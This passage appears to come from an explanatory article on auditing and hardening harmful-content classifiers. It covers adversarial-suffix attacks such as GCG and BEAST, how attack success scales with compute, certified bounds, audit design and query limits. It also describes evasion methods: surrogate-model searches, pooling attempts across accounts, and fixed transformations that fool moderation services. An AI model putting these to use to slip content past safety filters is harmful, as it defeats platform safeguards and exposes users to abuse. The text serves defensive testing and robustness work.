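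The attacks add a short string of tokens to the text instead of rewording it. The strongest, GCG, uses gradients to shortlist changes to the string and then tests them. BEAST builds the string by beam search, and a baseline attack picks tokens at random. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

But success also rose smoothly when the attacker used more computing power. The researchers fitted the relationship

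log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b,

where p is the success rate, C is the computing power the attack uses, and a and b depend on the model and the attack. Suppose a is 1 and a search succeeds on 2% of texts, so the odds are 1 to 49. With ten times the computing power the odds become 10 to 49, a success rate of 17%. With a hundred times, it is 67%. A developer who tests at several budgets can see how fast success is rising, which a single low figure does not show.

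At every model size, doubling the computing power spent on adversarial training less than doubled the amount the attacker needed for a 2% success rate, so in that sense the attacker had the advantage. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, but more computing power, to become as robust as smaller ones. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually take less computing power than attack. That is an extrapolation, and the attacker's advantage was larger for attacks outside the training data.

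The comparison also leaves out that a developer trains a classifier once, while an attacker may run a new search for every message. An attacker with one valuable message can use far more computation on it than a spammer can use on each of a million.

Classifiers trained on GCG, a strong attack, also resisted BEAST, a weaker one. Training on random strings, a weaker attack than GCG, lowered GCG's success against small models only from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less. After training on attack strings at the end of a text, large models were fairly robust to strings inserted nine tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

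Rewording has a similar problem, because attackers can change characters, words or whole sentences. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that a defence built for one of these levels may work well against attacks at that level and badly against the others. In their detector, a language model writes several rewordings of each incoming text, and the detector combines the classifiers' scores for all of them. If an advert written to evade the filter scores 0.40 and five rewordings score 0.75 each, the plain average is 0.69, and the filter blocks the advert.

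The researchers report better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist texts. They also prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct verdict, and this bound rises with the number of rewordings. They assume that the rewordings keep the meaning and that the classifiers generally judge them correctly. If the language model copies a coded word into every rewording, the average score may stay low. Auditors of such a detector have to attack the whole system, because a search can look for texts whose rewordings also pass.

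### What a failed search proves

A failed search shows only that one method, using particular transformations, constraints and a set number of queries, found no version of the tested texts that evaded this version of the classifier at this threshold. A failed greedy search is especially weak evidence of robustness, because it may have passed over a change that would have worked when combined with a second one.

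If the developer repeats the search on 300 randomly chosen texts and it fails on all of them, they can be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar texts. This limit doesn't apply to a wider search or one that uses a different source of substitutes.

A *certified bound* is a proof that no edit of a given kind can change the verdict. Suppose a spam filter adds up evidence and blocks any advert with a total above 0. One advert has a total of 2.0 and three replaceable words, and the permitted substitutes can lower the total by at most 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Every combination leaves at least 0.8, which proves without any search that the filter will block them all. If the three limits added up to 2.4, the proof would fail, but there might still be no text that evades the filter, because the limits can overstate the substitutes' actual effect.

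La Malfa and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks. They take a region of the embedding space around the original words and calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could give for that region. To make this calculation manageable, they bound each nonlinear function in the network with straight lines above and below it. If the classification is the same across the whole range, no word replacement inside the region can change it. The region also includes points that correspond to no real word, so the method may fail to certify a text that is safe.

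There can therefore be edits that the proof does not cover and that the search has not shown to work. La Malfa and colleagues used networks far smaller than current guard models, and their certificates cover only word replacements, not misspellings or paraphrases.

### Choosing a search for each task

Replay is suited to *regression tests*, which check after each update that old errors have not come back. It takes one query per stored example. A developer can also run a ranked greedy search with fixed settings on the same sample of texts each time. At 150 queries per 50-word text, a sample of 1,000 takes 150,000 queries. With that sample size, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small changes between versions are weak evidence of a real difference.

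Variety in the training data matters more than finding the best possible version of each text. A classifier learns less from ten variants of one advert that differ by a synonym than from ten different disguises. Ranked greedy search can generate most of the examples with little computation, and beam search can be tried on the texts where greedy search fails. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that training only on weak attacks would leave a classifier vulnerable to stronger ones. The training set should include misspellings, synonyms and language-model paraphrases, since protection against one may not carry over to another.

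A final audit should use new texts, along with at least one search method and at least one source of rewordings that were not used in training. Otherwise the audit mostly measures how well the classifier has learned to handle the attacks used in training. If the training data came from ranked greedy search and beam search, the audit could add swarm search. If the developer then trains on the audit's results, the next audit needs new texts.

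### Query limits and monitoring

An outsider can rarely make as many attempts as an auditor, because platforms limit posting and may notice repeated attempts. Suppose each rewording has an independent 5% chance of passing. Someone with 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, but this falls to 40% if the platform suspends the account after ten. Ten such accounts whose users share results would have 100 attempts in total and a more than 99% chance of success, so the platform has to recognise similar messages across accounts.

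Query limits do less against evasion that needs no feedback. An attacker can search on a surrogate classifier and submit only the finished text, or apply a standard disguise without testing it first. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services with seven fixed transformations that were not adapted to any of them. In a larger test of OpenAI's service, many decisions changed at low or moderate strengths of transformation. The study used about 600,000 queries in total to measure how often this happens, but an attacker using one of these transformations only needs to post the altered image.

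An audit's success rate is an average over all the texts attempted, but a spammer can judge success by a single advert, abandoning those that fail and sending thousands of copies of the one that passes. The harm depends on how quickly the platform notices and blocks the copies.

A developer needs results from two searches, one with full access to scores and many queries, and one limited to verdicts and perhaps 50 attempts, as an outsider's would be. If only the restricted search fails, the platform's limits may be providing most of the protection, and a leaked model or a good surrogate could remove it without any change to the classifier.
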